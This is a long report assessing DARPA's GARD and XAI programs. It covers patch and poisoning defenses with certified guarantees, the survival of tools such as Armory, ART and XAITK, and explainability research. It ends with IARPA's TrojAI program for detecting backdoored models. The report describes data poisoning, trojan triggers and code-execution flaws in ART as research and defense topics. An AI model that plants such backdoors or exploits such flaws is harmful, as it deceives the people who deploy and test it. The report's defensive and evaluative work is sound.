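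The defense also worked against some patch shapes it had not seen in training. It was less effective when the attacker made the patch fainter, because faint patches are harder to find. The proof covers only the second stage, so there is no guarantee if an attacker finds a better way to fool the first.

Recovering 86% of the lost precision would beat DARPA's Phase 2 target for DFOM but miss the Phase 3 target of 95%. DIBD, which compares the new defense with a standard one, is 1.3 under the fixed attack and 8.2 under the adaptive one when JPEG compression is the standard. The ratio rose even though Segment and Complete did slightly worse under the adaptive attack, because compression did much worse. These figures come from the inventors' own tests, so they don't show how the defense did in a GARD evaluation.

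Liu and colleagues also tried the defense on 138 photographs from APRICOT. It reduced the share of patches that produced their intended object from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 patches to 3. This is encouraging, but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few successes. The printed patches also could not be adapted to the defense.

Another GARD team, led by Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, planned to use "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence" to improve object detection in images and video (Intel, 2020). Such a detector might, for example, flag a car as suspicious if it appears in only one frame of a video. An attacker would then have to produce a whole scene that makes sense, which should be harder than producing one false object.

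### Guarantees against patches and poisoned data

GARD also funded defenses with mathematical guarantees. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* describes a method that classifies narrow bands of an image separately, then takes a vote. The method's results varied greatly with the difficulty of the images.

| Dataset | Patch | Accuracy, clean | Certified accuracy |
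|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5 × 5 pixels | 96.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten categories) | 5 × 5 pixels | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 categories) | 42 × 42 pixels | 44.6% | 13.9% |

On CIFAR-10 this was a large advance, because the only earlier certified method had reached 30.3%, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. The new method also took about 2.5 hours to train on one graphics processor instead of 15.4. But DARPA wanted GARD to use image datasets on the scale of ImageNet, and at that scale the guarantee covered only about one image in seven.

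The certified method's 13.9% accuracy is better than it looks. The best practical defense against ImageNet patches of this size had a clean accuracy of 71%, but other researchers designed an attack that reduced its accuracy to 14%. The certified method guarantees about the same accuracy against every possible patch of that size, while a better attack could reduce the practical defense's accuracy further. However, the certified method makes the model much less accurate on ordinary images, and few owners would accept that unless they expected frequent attacks.

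*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that the original method requires a lot of computation, but that combining it with a vision transformer, a newer type of neural network, improves the guarantees with less computation and no substantial loss of clean accuracy. PatchGuard, a rival method, certifies more images for one patch size but gives no protection against slightly larger patches, according to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021).

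A similar voting scheme can protect against poisoned training data, the other kind of attack that GARD teams could choose to work on. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training images into *k* separate groups and trains one classifier on each, and the classifiers then vote. Each image's content determines its group, so adding or removing one image affects only one classifier. Levine and Feizi also developed the band-voting defense, but it is unconfirmed whether GARD helped fund Deep Partition Aggregation.

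If the winning answer gets *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is certain to survive

ρ = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

additions or removals. Here *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 250 classifiers vote, with 140 for "stop sign" and 109 for "speed limit". The lead is 31 votes. Each corrupted classifier can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two, so the answer is safe against 15 changes. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

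For handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the correct answer on at least half of the test images even if an attacker added or removed more than 500 training images. For German traffic signs the number was 20, and for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it was nine. An attacker who can add nine images to a dataset can probably add ten, so the guarantee for CIFAR-10 has little practical value. It still gave researchers a proven figure to improve on, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the method by using each training image in more than one classifier.

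Armory includes two reference points for practical defenses against poisoning. One is a filter that discards training examples at random, and the other is a "perfect" filter that represents a defense that catches every poisoned example. A team can see where its own filter falls between the two, which is more informative than DIBD when the standard defense is useless.

### What Draper reported, and image robustness today

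In his Open Source Initiative interview, about a year before he expected GARD to end, Draper said researchers were getting better at defending AI systems and at evaluating the defenses, but still lacked a deep theoretical understanding of the threats and their limits. He wanted something like the theory of encryption, in which a longer key adds a known amount of security, and said there was "still a long way to go".

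A theoretical foundation was the first of three objectives in GARD's solicitation, so this was a frank admission from the person running the program. His claim of practical progress is harder to check because he gave no scores. Segment and Complete supports his claim for visible patches on object detectors, but the certified results at ImageNet's scale show that the field was far from the guarantees in the program's name.

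Draper also did not expect anyone to find a defense that was "perfect forever". He compared the contest to cat and mouse and hoped that a shared toolbox would let developers install each new defense quickly. Ordinary computer security works this way, and it is a more realistic aim than the 95% recovery DARPA had set for Phase 3. It also makes the program's success depend on people continuing to update the tools.

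Image models remain vulnerable. The best defense on Carlini's leaderboard got only 71% of images right under attack, and in 2025 defenses against patch attacks still often reduced speed and accuracy. *ARMOR++* (2026) tested software that detects faked images and found that adversarial training made attacks less successful but did not stop them. A new attack succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the strongest conventional attack, so an evaluator who used only the conventional attack would have underestimated the risk by about two-thirds.

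Defenses for language models have the same weakness against attackers who adapt. *WARD* (2026), a guard for AI agents that browse the web, is therefore trained partly against a program that keeps rewriting its attacks to get past the guard.

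## What happened to the software, datasets and questionnaires

Draper's hope that developers would install each new defense from a shared toolbox depended on someone keeping the toolbox in working order after DARPA stopped paying for it. XAI ended in 2021, and GARD's planned four years ran until the end of November 2023. A product of either program has outlasted its funding if it meets four conditions:

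- Its developers released a new version after the program ended.
- A named organization or group is responsible for it.
- People outside the program use it.
- Someone has used it in new work since the program ended.

The fact that people can still download a tool shows much less. Files can stay on a public server for years after their developers have moved on, but the other software they rely on keeps changing, and the tool will eventually fail to run unless somebody keeps repairing it. The last two versions of Armory, GARD's testbed, only fixed crashes caused by such changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a page in an index of open-source software. NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, had dropped a name that Armory's code still used.

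The table gives the latest dated information on each product as of October 2026.

| Product | Latest known version | Owner | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armory, the original testbed | 0.19.2, late 2023 or January 2024 | Two Six Technologies | 227 downloads a month in 2025 |
| armory-library, its replacement | 24.6.1, June 2024 | Two Six Technologies | Part of a Pentagon testing project; 3 downloads a week in May 2026 |
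| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 1.20.1, July 2025 | LF AI & Data Foundation, with IBM leading development | 27,716 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026 |
| Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) | 0.14.2, current in February 2026 | Kitware | Part of the same Pentagon project; armory-library uses it |
| APRICOT photographs | 2019 | MITRE | A GARD-funded team in 2021; later use unconfirmed |
| Google's self-study exercises | Public by December 2021; later updates unconfirmed | Google Research | Unconfirmed |
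| XAI questionnaires | Revised in 2023 | The psychology team's researchers | Use outside the program unconfirmed |

### Armory and its replacement

Armory's development followed the schedule of GARD's evaluations. Its developers issued versions for the sixth, seventh and eighth evaluations, the last of them in October 2023. DARPA had planned two evaluations a year for four years, so the program seems to have held all eight. After the October version, the developers released only the two repairs. Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the original code as 19 January 2024, less than two months after GARD's planned end.

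By then Two Six Technologies had a replacement, armory-library, first released in August 2023. In a notice added to the original and reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the developers reserve the old version for GARD's teams and direct everyone else to the new one. This overlap was good planning, because the people who knew the old code could write its successor while DARPA was still paying them.

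The replacement does less, however. The original ran whole evaluations inside containers, while armory-library is an ordinary software library that engineers call from their own programs, which makes it easier to add to an existing test routine. But it specializes in attacks that alter a model's inputs, according to the developers' description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, and attacks on training data (poisoning) are "planned for future releases". GARD had tested defenses against both, and late versions of the original added new poisoning tests for images and audio. Anyone who wants to repeat those tests has to use the abandoned version.

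DARPA's two headline scores, DFOM and DIBD, aren't among the measures the developers list for armory-library either. The list includes accuracy, precision, recall and mean average precision, each calculated on normal data, under attack, and under attack with a defense. A user could work out DFOM from these measures, but would need another run with a standard defense to get DIBD.

The latest version of armory-library dates from June 2024, seven months after GARD's planned end, so it meets the first condition. Three people made 73 changes to the code in the year to July 2025, but depscope's *armory-library*, a page from a service that rates software packages, still listed the June 2024 version in May 2026. Anyone who installed the package in the usual way would have received none of those changes.

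There is little sign that people outside the project used Armory-library. It had 61 downloads a month in August 2025, when the abandoned original had 227. Only five people had ever filed a bug report or request for the new library, and Ecosyste.ms classes the reports it counted as coming from project collaborators or contributors. Some of the original's downloads may come from automated systems that were never switched to the new library, so its higher number is weak evidence that people preferred it.

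### ART, which IBM started before GARD

ART, the library that supplied many of Armory's attacks, did much better. IBM created it and released it publicly in 2018, the year before DARPA announced GARD. In June 2020 it joined the LF AI & Data Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects. The foundation promoted ART to its highest project level in December 2021, which required evidence of wide adoption, contributions from several organizations and open rules for running the project. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes IBM's team as still leading development after IBM donated ART to the foundation.

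ART had users outside GARD while the program was still running. In 2021 a chair of one of the foundation's committees listed contributors and adopters that included General Motors, Microsoft and Kyushu University, as well as GARD participants such as MITRE and Intel. A Microsoft security specialist said that Counterfit, the company's toolkit for attacking AI systems, built on libraries like ART. Both statements come from an announcement celebrating the project, but the decision by Microsoft, a competitor, to build on IBM's software is better evidence of outside use than a download count.

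The toolbox's later download numbers are also much larger than Armory's. The pepy.tech statistics page *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* recorded 27,716 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026 and 1.9 million in total. Some of these come from automated software tests, many of which download a fresh copy each time they run. About 63% of downloads in the previous quarter were of the latest version, so the traffic doesn't come only from old programs that nobody has updated.

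Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD built on ART, IBM's existing library, and "made it better". The release history partly supports him. Armory's developers adopted successive versions of ART during the program, and one of those versions improved a video-tracking attack that GARD's tests used. In 2021 DARPA hoped to make ART "a definitive standard for users" by adding datasets and evaluation procedures. But IBM had already moved the project to a permanent home six months after GARD's planned start, so ART would probably have continued without the program, perhaps with fewer attacks on video and physical objects.

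ART has survived, but it may not be well maintained. Its latest version came out on 7 July 2025, and no other had followed by June 2026, 11 months later. Over its history, releases have been about five weeks apart on average, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page that tracks releases and known security flaws.

The same page lists three critical flaws in versions up to and including the latest, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. All three are in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs across many computers. One lets an attacker hide a program inside a model file, and the program runs when ART loads the model for testing. The other two let an attacker run code by typing it into certain settings. People who don't use the Kubeflow component are probably safe from these flaws. But the first flaw is especially bad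 in a security tool, because testers often handle models from people they have no reason to trust. No release had fixed that flaw by mid-2026.

### What remains of XAI

Kitware, a software company that did not lead any of XAI's 11 teams, maintains the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the toolkit came out of the DARPA program, and a one-year project produced its first version. Its main package, xaitk-saliency, makes saliency maps. The toolkit's documentation covers image classification, image comparison, object detection and reinforcement learning.

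depscope's *xaitk-saliency* listed version 0.14.2 in February 2026, more than four years after XAI ended. The service gave the package 20 out of 25 for maintenance, compared with 5 out of 25 for armory-library, but gave both of them 0 out of 20 for popularity. Hu, Tunison and colleagues, in *Xaitk-Saliency*, published a description of the software, but all four authors worked for Kitware, so the paper isn't evidence of outside use.

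XAITK lets people produce explanations, but it does not include XAI's experiments on whether explanations help anyone. Someone can generate a saliency map in XAITK without learning whether it helps users make better decisions. By contrast, the software that DARPA passed on from GARD was mainly for testing.

The questionnaires are the part of XAI's evaluation most likely to last. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published a revised set in 2023, two years after the program ended, so the questionnaires still have identifiable owners. How widely researchers outside the program use them is unconfirmed, and that matters more than how recently they were revised.

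A questionnaire is also far easier to maintain than a testbed. Researchers can copy the statements from the published paper, and changes to software such as NumPy won't affect them. The satisfaction scale leaves a blank for the type of system, so a researcher could use it for a chatbot as easily as for an image classifier, but should first check that it still measures what it is supposed to. The psychology team's small test of the scale used explanations of everyday devices such as cruise control, and a fluent chatbot may be much better than a badly written paragraph at making a wrong explanation satisfying.

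### GARD's photographs and exercises

APRICOT, the set of photographs of printed patches, also needs little technical upkeep, although changes to programming libraries might break the code that reads the photographs. Liu and colleagues tested their patch defense on some of the photographs in 2021, but GARD funded that work. The patches target three particular object detectors, so APRICOT becomes less informative as developers replace those detectors. The Dynamic APRICOT follow-up partly addresses this problem because its green screens let researchers add new patches.

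Google's exercises teach people to break simple defenses, and their lessons about common mistakes can stay useful long after those defenses are obsolete. On its GARD page, the Department of Defense offers both products to researchers and encourages them to "check back often for updates". The page gives no update dates, so it shows only that the products are available. Intel's *Security in AI* also describes a demonstration of simulation toolkits developed under GARD. None of the four products on the government's page has that name, so the page may understate what the teams built.

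### The Pentagon takes up both programs' tools

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) adopted tools from both programs through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC develops common software for testing AI models, so that each military program doesn't have to build its own. CDAO's slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) list ART, Armory and XAITK among 11 tools.

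A report on the demand for such tools, quoted in the slides, found that programs were "investing locally" in testing but wanted central support. Kitware similarly complained that separate programs were developing their own tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together or were mature enough to rely on. JATIC paid for the work that would make research software usable by other people, such as simple installation and common formats for models and data. A research team has little reason to do this work for itself, because it can usually make its software work well enough for its own experiments.

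This work was not cheap, but it cost far less than the research. Kitware received $2.2 million for a one-year second phase, covering XAITK and a separate toolkit for simulating image problems. That is slightly more than DARPA had planned to pay any one XAI team for a year. Armory-library's developers acknowledge an Army contract for JATIC as well as their DARPA contract, but they do not give the Army contract's value.

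JATIC concentrated first on image classification and object detection, which probably explains why armory-library emphasizes those tasks and offers less on poisoning than the original Armory. JATIC also brought the two DARPA programs' software together. Armory-library lists both ART and xaitk-saliency as packages it uses, so an engineer can attack a model and then look at a map of what misled it.

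Public download counts miss at least some of the military use. To get JATIC's current tools in 2024, people had to register on its own server with a military, government or government-affiliated research email address. The tools could therefore be in regular use inside the Pentagon even with three public downloads a week. But Kitware said the second phase aimed to increase adoption across the department, which suggests that adoption was still limited when that phase began. Neither CDAO nor Kitware said how many users there were.

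None of the 11 tools measures what users understand. CDAO has a separate framework for testing whether AI systems help people interpret a situation and make decisions. XAI's questionnaires and experimental designs would fit naturally there, but it is unconfirmed whether CDAO uses either. In the 2024 slides, the office warned that generative AI had made it "even more vital" to evaluate the person and the AI together, which was the basic idea behind XAI's user studies.

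CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until 2025, when the Pentagon had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts warned that this could sideline the office's work. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, said the move let the office work much more quickly. CDAO's guidance page *Testing and Evaluation* still offered JATIC as a resource in July 2026, but that does not show whether the office was still paying for every tool in it.

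NIST, the federal measurement institute, also has a testbed called Dioptra that resembles Armory. NIST's *Why Dioptra* explains that researchers can swap in different datasets, models and evaluations, and it uses attacks on AI models as its motivating example. NIST began developing Dioptra as open source in 2022 and fully released it in July 2024, partly to meet a requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Armory and ART were public by the time open development began, so NIST could have drawn on them, but no link to GARD is confirmed. If there was none, two federal agencies paid for testbeds that do much the same job.

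### Why some products lasted

ART may have survived because the tool itself was older than GARD. Its developers already had reasons to work on it that did not depend on DARPA, and it soon had contributors from outside IBM. Having an owner that existed before the program does not seem to be enough, since MITRE and Google both existed long before GARD, yet neither the APRICOT photographs nor the self-study exercises have a confirmed later update. ART is only one case, however, and IBM's decision to hand it to a foundation may have mattered as much as its age.

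Having a government buyer better explains what happened to Armory and XAITK. Armory's regular releases stopped when GARD's evaluations did, and JATIC funded the version that continued. Kitware was still developing XAITK long after XAI ended, also with JATIC money. But a buyer can pay for maintenance without creating demand. Armory-library, though part of JATIC, went at least 23 months without a new release and attracted almost no visible public following.

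The questionnaires got a revised edition without any known government buyer. This fits a simpler explanation based on the cost of upkeep. A few researchers can revise a questionnaire as part of their normal academic work, but a testbed needs engineers every year. For the same reason, the photographs will probably remain usable longer than the software GARD used to test defenses on them.

Whether a tool suited language models explains less about its survival than one might expect. XAITK handles mainly images, yet Kitware kept developing it while language models received most of the attention. Armory's developers were still releasing versions for new GARD evaluations in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous, and stopped when the program ended. Even in 2024, JATIC chose to start with image models. The military uses these models to find objects in drone and satellite pictures, so a tool for testing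 them can keep a paying customer even if it attracts few researchers.

GARD's software tools, ART and Armory, are poorly suited to testing AI agents, which may limit their future use. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were asking companies for a new evaluation harness. They wanted software that, like Armory, could connect to AI models, run tests and score the results, but could also test AI agents and monitor models continuously. A bidder could reuse parts of ART or Armory for the attacks on image models, but would need mostly new software to test agents, because GARD's tools were built to count wrong answers and an agent can also do harm through its actions.

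## Which research communities lasted, and how much DARPA caused

Explainability and robustness both still have active research communities in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to DARPA.

### How to judge a program's effect on a field

The simplest method, counting papers before and after the program started, cannot separate DARPA's effect from the growth in almost every part of AI at the time. Paper counts at 13 leading AI conferences grew faster in every subfield after 2015, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), probably because of deep learning and larger, more open datasets.

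A fair count therefore compares a field's growth with that of AI research as a whole. Suppose explainability papers rise from 100 to 800 a year while all AI papers rise from 1,000 to 4,000. Explainability's share of AI research has only doubled, from 10% to 20%. If that share would otherwise have stayed at 10%, 400 of the 800 papers would have appeared anyway. DARPA may have caused some of the other 400, but so may anything else that drew researchers to explainability in particular.

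Counting the papers a program funded gives a more reliable number, because researchers usually name their sponsors in the acknowledgments. But an acknowledgment doesn't show whether the work depended on that sponsor's money. A laboratory with three sponsors may thank all of them for a paper it would have written with funding from only two.

DARPA's direct funding through XAI can explain only a small part of the field. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from roughly the past decade. The program's 11 system-building teams and its psychology team would have had to write about 150 papers each, or 38 a year for four years, to produce a tenth of them. If the program had a large effect, it must have come mostly through people DARPA didn't fund, who took up the subject because of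 the program or learned it from someone who had taken part.

The hardest part of judging DARPA's effect is estimating what would have happened without the program. DARPA looks for promising subjects, which tend to grow anyway, so rapid growth after a program starts may show only that the program manager chose well.

### Explainability was growing before the teams started work

DARPA published its XAI solicitation in August 2016, and the teams started in May 2017. Research and peer review take time, so few of the program's results could have appeared before 2018.

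The growth started earlier. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from AI conferences and found five from 2014 and three from 2015, then a steady rise from 2016 and a marked jump in 2018. Before 2017, researchers published fewer than ten papers a year on explainable AI for analyzing genes, proteins and other molecular data. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data* reports that this number later rose from 12 to 92 a year by 2022, or about 50% a year if the 12 date from 2017.

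The rise in 2016 came too early for DARPA's research to have caused it, though the solicitation may have attracted some attention late in the year. The jump in 2018 fits the program's schedule better. But the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018, and researchers were already debating whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The 2018 count would include papers on this question as well as papers prompted by DARPA.

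Research on explainable AI also kept growing after DARPA's XAI program ended in 2021. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2026), Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues analyzed 1,521 papers and found that publications rose steeply after 2020 and peaked in 2023 and 2024. Their sample is small, but a peak two or three years after the program ended suggests that the field did not depend on DARPA's contracts. Research on responsible AI, a broader category that includes explainability, has grown every year since 2019. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 1,278 such papers at leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 992 in 2023.

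All these counts of explainability papers depend on the words researchers use. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and warned that the field's terminology is much newer than its research. Someone who extracted readable rules from neural networks in 2010 might not have called the work "explainable AI", but probably would today. A keyword search would then show growth where only the label had changed. Some older communities clearly joined the new field. About a third of the contributions in *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* came from specialists in fuzzy logic, a decades-old method of reasoning with degrees of truth.

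### DARPA popularized a name and a definition

The term "XAI" predates DARPA's program. Van Lent and colleagues first used it in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and DARPA cited their paper in its solicitation. The taxonomy credits DARPA with making the term popular. It cites a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada for this, but names the influential DARPA paper as Gunning and Aha's, which came out a year after the survey. Adadi and Berrada must have meant an earlier DARPA document.

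The field's most cited survey provides better evidence. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications and started from Gunning's definition of XAI. They criticized it for leaving out other reasons to want explanations, such as checking that a system is fair, and proposed a definition based on the audience. All 12 authors worked in Spain or France, whereas DARPA's team leaders were American. The survey had 8,402 citations in the data that Shrinivasa and colleagues used, so many researchers have probably encountered DARPA's definition there.

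This influence is real, but a search of funding acknowledgments would miss it. Rankings of individual researchers don't help much either. The survey's 12 authors hold 12 of the top 16 places in Shrinivasa and colleagues' list of the field's most cited researchers, though several have only two or three papers in the data. The list mainly reflects the success of one survey, so we can't tell from it whether the people DARPA funded went on to lead the field.

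### The research DARPA built on

In the solicitation, DARPA illustrated "model induction" with a method called LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had made public six months earlier, in February 2016. LIME fits a simple model that has to be accurate only for inputs close to the one it explains.

LIME became one of the field's standard methods. Jacovi found that computer science papers on explainability cited the LIME paper, by Ribeiro and colleagues, more than any other work in computer science. A 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus on visualizing the layers of a neural network was also in the top ten. DARPA had cited both papers in 2016. Researchers would have had these methods even if the program had never existed.

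LIME came before DARPA's work on explainable AI, but people in the field sometimes reverse the order. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) says that DARPA's work "led to a new area of research" and gives LIME as an example. DARPA may have encouraged more people to develop such methods.

DARPA may have had more influence on which psychologists computer scientists read. In its August 2016 solicitation, DARPA referred bidders to two works by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo on how people use explanations. Both appear in Jacovi's list of the ten psychology papers that computer scientists working on explainability cite most. DARPA may have introduced many of these researchers to her work, or they might have found it anyway. Citations from before the solicitation would help show which is true.

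Some of the program's participants also had a modest influence on how the field thinks about evaluation, through work that outsiders used after the program ended. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the turn toward measuring explanations as a milestone and cites a 2021 paper co-written by Mueller, of XAI's psychology team. Eric Ragan, whom DARPA had listed on two of the system-building teams, co-wrote a 2018 survey on how to design and evaluate explainable systems. Jacovi later used that survey as a source for his collection of papers.

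### Did other researchers start testing explanations on people?

DARPA's most distinctive requirement was that teams test their explanations on users. If the program changed how the field works, researchers outside it should have adopted this practice.

The largest study of the question had a bleak result. Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, did the study with Pentagon funding. They spent three months with a librarian designing a search of Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications. They included preprints but left out reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. Three people with a background in explainable AI read each paper on the final list and scored it 1 if its authors had tested their method on people in any way, and 0 if they hadn't.

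| Papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract | 18,254 | 100% |
| Also with a phrase about testing or feedback from people | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tested the method on people | 128 | 0.70% |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article about the study gives the last number as 126, which also rounds to 0.7%. In the article, Suh says the team had expected 40%, or perhaps 30% "if we were feeling a bit pessimistic."

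Many of the 128 tests were weak. In 13 papers, the researchers did not report how many people took part, and in several others they relied on just two or three experts. Some researchers tested college students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with one that was obviously worse. The psychology team in DARPA's program had warned against relying on such opinions.

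However, 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because the search defined a human test too narrowly. The final list included only papers whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" almost immediately before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "User study", a common name for this kind of research, did not count, and neither did a sentence such as "we recruited 120 participants". Suh and colleagues never read the 18,001 papers that the search excluded, but their headline figure counts all of them as having no human test. If 5% of those papers did include one, the true total would be about 1,030 papers, or 5.6%.

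Other reviews suggest that the Lincoln Laboratory search missed many studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers only saliency maps, yet it found 52 publications with user studies. If only 128 such papers existed across all kinds of explanation, saliency maps would account for about 40% of them, which is possible but seems less likely than an incomplete search. Nauta and colleagues read about 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users.

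Suh and colleagues considered that their search might be wrong by a factor of ten, which would raise the rate to 7%, still only about a third of what Nauta and colleagues found. Part of the gap must come from the choice of papers, since a database search picks up many minor publications that would not get into a leading conference. A random sample of 400 of the excluded papers would largely settle the question, because if the true rate among them is 5%, the sample would estimate it to within about two percentage points.

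The Lincoln Laboratory study also combines ten years of papers into a single figure, so it cannot show whether testing became more common after DARPA started the program. The other evidence on timing is thin. Miller and colleagues looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found no tests on people. Most publications with user studies of saliency maps appeared after 2020, but the number of papers without such studies was also growing quickly.

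The idea of testing on users also did not come from DARPA alone. The solicitation cited a 2015 project by Kulesza and colleagues as a model because they had developed principles for explaining a simple text classifier, built a prototype and evaluated its explanations. In 2017, Miller and colleagues made their own case for using social science. Of the 253 papers on Suh and colleagues' list, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, and only six of those included a test on people.

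So the program's main norm, testing with users, probably spread to a minority of researchers. That minority is likely much larger than 0.7%, but even on Nauta and colleagues' figure, four out of five papers had no test with users. Far more people adopted DARPA's vocabulary than its standard of evidence. This is unsurprising, because using a new term takes little effort, while a user study takes months and may show that a method doesn't work. When Suh's team presented the results at a conference in 2025, researchers in medicine, privacy and security said their own fields had the same problem. The time and risk involved in user studies may explain the lack of them more than any failure by DARPA to persuade researchers.

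The field did not settle on shared measures either. A year after XAI ended, Gilpin and colleagues wrote that explainability had "no common definition, metrics, or benchmarks for success". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still found no standardized data for tracking progress on explainability.

### From GARD's contracts to later papers

Robustness research had an even stronger community before DARPA arrived, but some later papers acknowledge GARD's support. For example, GARD helped pay for Levine and Feizi's band-voting defense against patches, which researchers outside the original project later improved by combining it with vision transformers.

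Segment and Complete, a GARD-funded paper, tested its defense partly on MITRE's photographs of printed patches. MITRE was also part of GARD, so this case of one group using another's work is only weak evidence about the wider field.

The 2024 paper on physical attacks that acknowledges GARD came out after the program's planned end. Papers often appear a year or more after the research, so this is weak evidence that the work continued without DARPA's money.

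All three examples concern attacks on image models. It is unconfirmed whether GARD also supported later research on the security of language models or on watermarking (hiding a signal in text or images to identify them as AI-generated). It is also unconfirmed whether XAI supported current research on the internal workings of neural networks. That research has a clear predecessor in a paper by Zeiler and Fergus, but the paper came out three years before the XAI teams started.

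In the best-documented change of subject, Carnegie Mellon's XAI team moved from autonomous systems to sabotaged image classifiers, the subject of the TrojAI program. The government funded that work too, so the example shows one public program leading to another rather than a research community that could support itself.

Even a complete set of acknowledgments would give only a rough idea of GARD's effect. It would show that GARD funded Levine and Feizi, but not whether they would have had the same idea with another sponsor's money, or whether the researchers who improved their method would otherwise have found a different starting point. Each later improvement makes DARPA's share of the credit harder to judge.

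### Did DARPA found these communities or fund them?

For robustness, the evidence clearly favors the second reading. Before GARD, researchers were already publishing many attacks and defenses, including at leading conferences, and a major company was maintaining shared software. GARD gave some of these researchers money and harder problems, especially physical attacks on object detectors. It did not change how the field measures robustness, since researchers outside the program still mostly report robust accuracy rather than DARPA's figures of merit.

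DARPA's influence on XAI is harder to judge. The methods that became standard predated the program or came from outside it, and the number of papers was rising before the teams started. But fuzzy logic specialists, psychologists, doctors and people who studied neural networks had no obvious reason to think of themselves as a single field until a well-known program with a short name and a clear definition gave them one. Jacovi found that a growing share of explainability papers had authors from two or more disciplines, as DARPA had hoped when it called for more contact between machine learning and the study of how people use computers. He did not test whether DARPA caused this. DARPA seems to have funded a community that was already forming and helped its members see themselves as one field sooner.

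Better evidence could overturn that judgment. If DARPA founded the field, many leading explainability researchers should have first published on the subject after August 2016, and a good number should have cited the program as a reason for starting. If DARPA only funded the field, most of them should have worked on the subject before then, perhaps under another name, and explainability should have grown much like related subjects that had no comparable program. Anyone with access to a large publication database could check these predictions.

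The most informative records are probably in DARPA's files. The agency reviewed the XAI proposals before choosing whom to fund, so it should know which bidders narrowly missed out. These bidders had similar ideas and abilities to the weakest winners, so comparing the two groups would help isolate the effect of the funding. Suppose that by 2024 the narrow winners had each published an average of 40 papers on explainability and the narrow losers 30. The contracts would then account for about ten papers per team, or a quarter of the winners' output. With so few teams, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The comparison would also miss any effect that the program had on winners and losers alike, such as popularizing the name "XAI".

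## Designing a state-run evaluation for AI safety research

Besides XAI and GARD, governments that want to fund a shared evaluation can study TrojAI, IARPA's program on detecting sabotaged AI models. NIST repeatedly tested the teams' software on models the teams had never seen.

### How TrojAI worked

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, published its solicitation in May and started work in 2020 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). Each team had to build a detector, a program that examines a trained model and estimates the probability that someone has planted a trigger in it. The detector did not get the model's training data, because IARPA had in mind a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier.

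NIST organized the work in rounds. For each round, it trained a collection of models, about half of them with triggers, and usually divided them into three sets. It published the training set so teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set on its own server, where a team could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours. NIST used the third set, the holdout, to check whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

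Each team uploaded its detector in a container. NIST's server ran it on a virtual machine with no internet connection, then posted the score on a public leaderboard. NIST did not send the test models to the teams, since researchers might have inspected them by hand and IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically. At first, a single server with six graphics processors ran all the tests.

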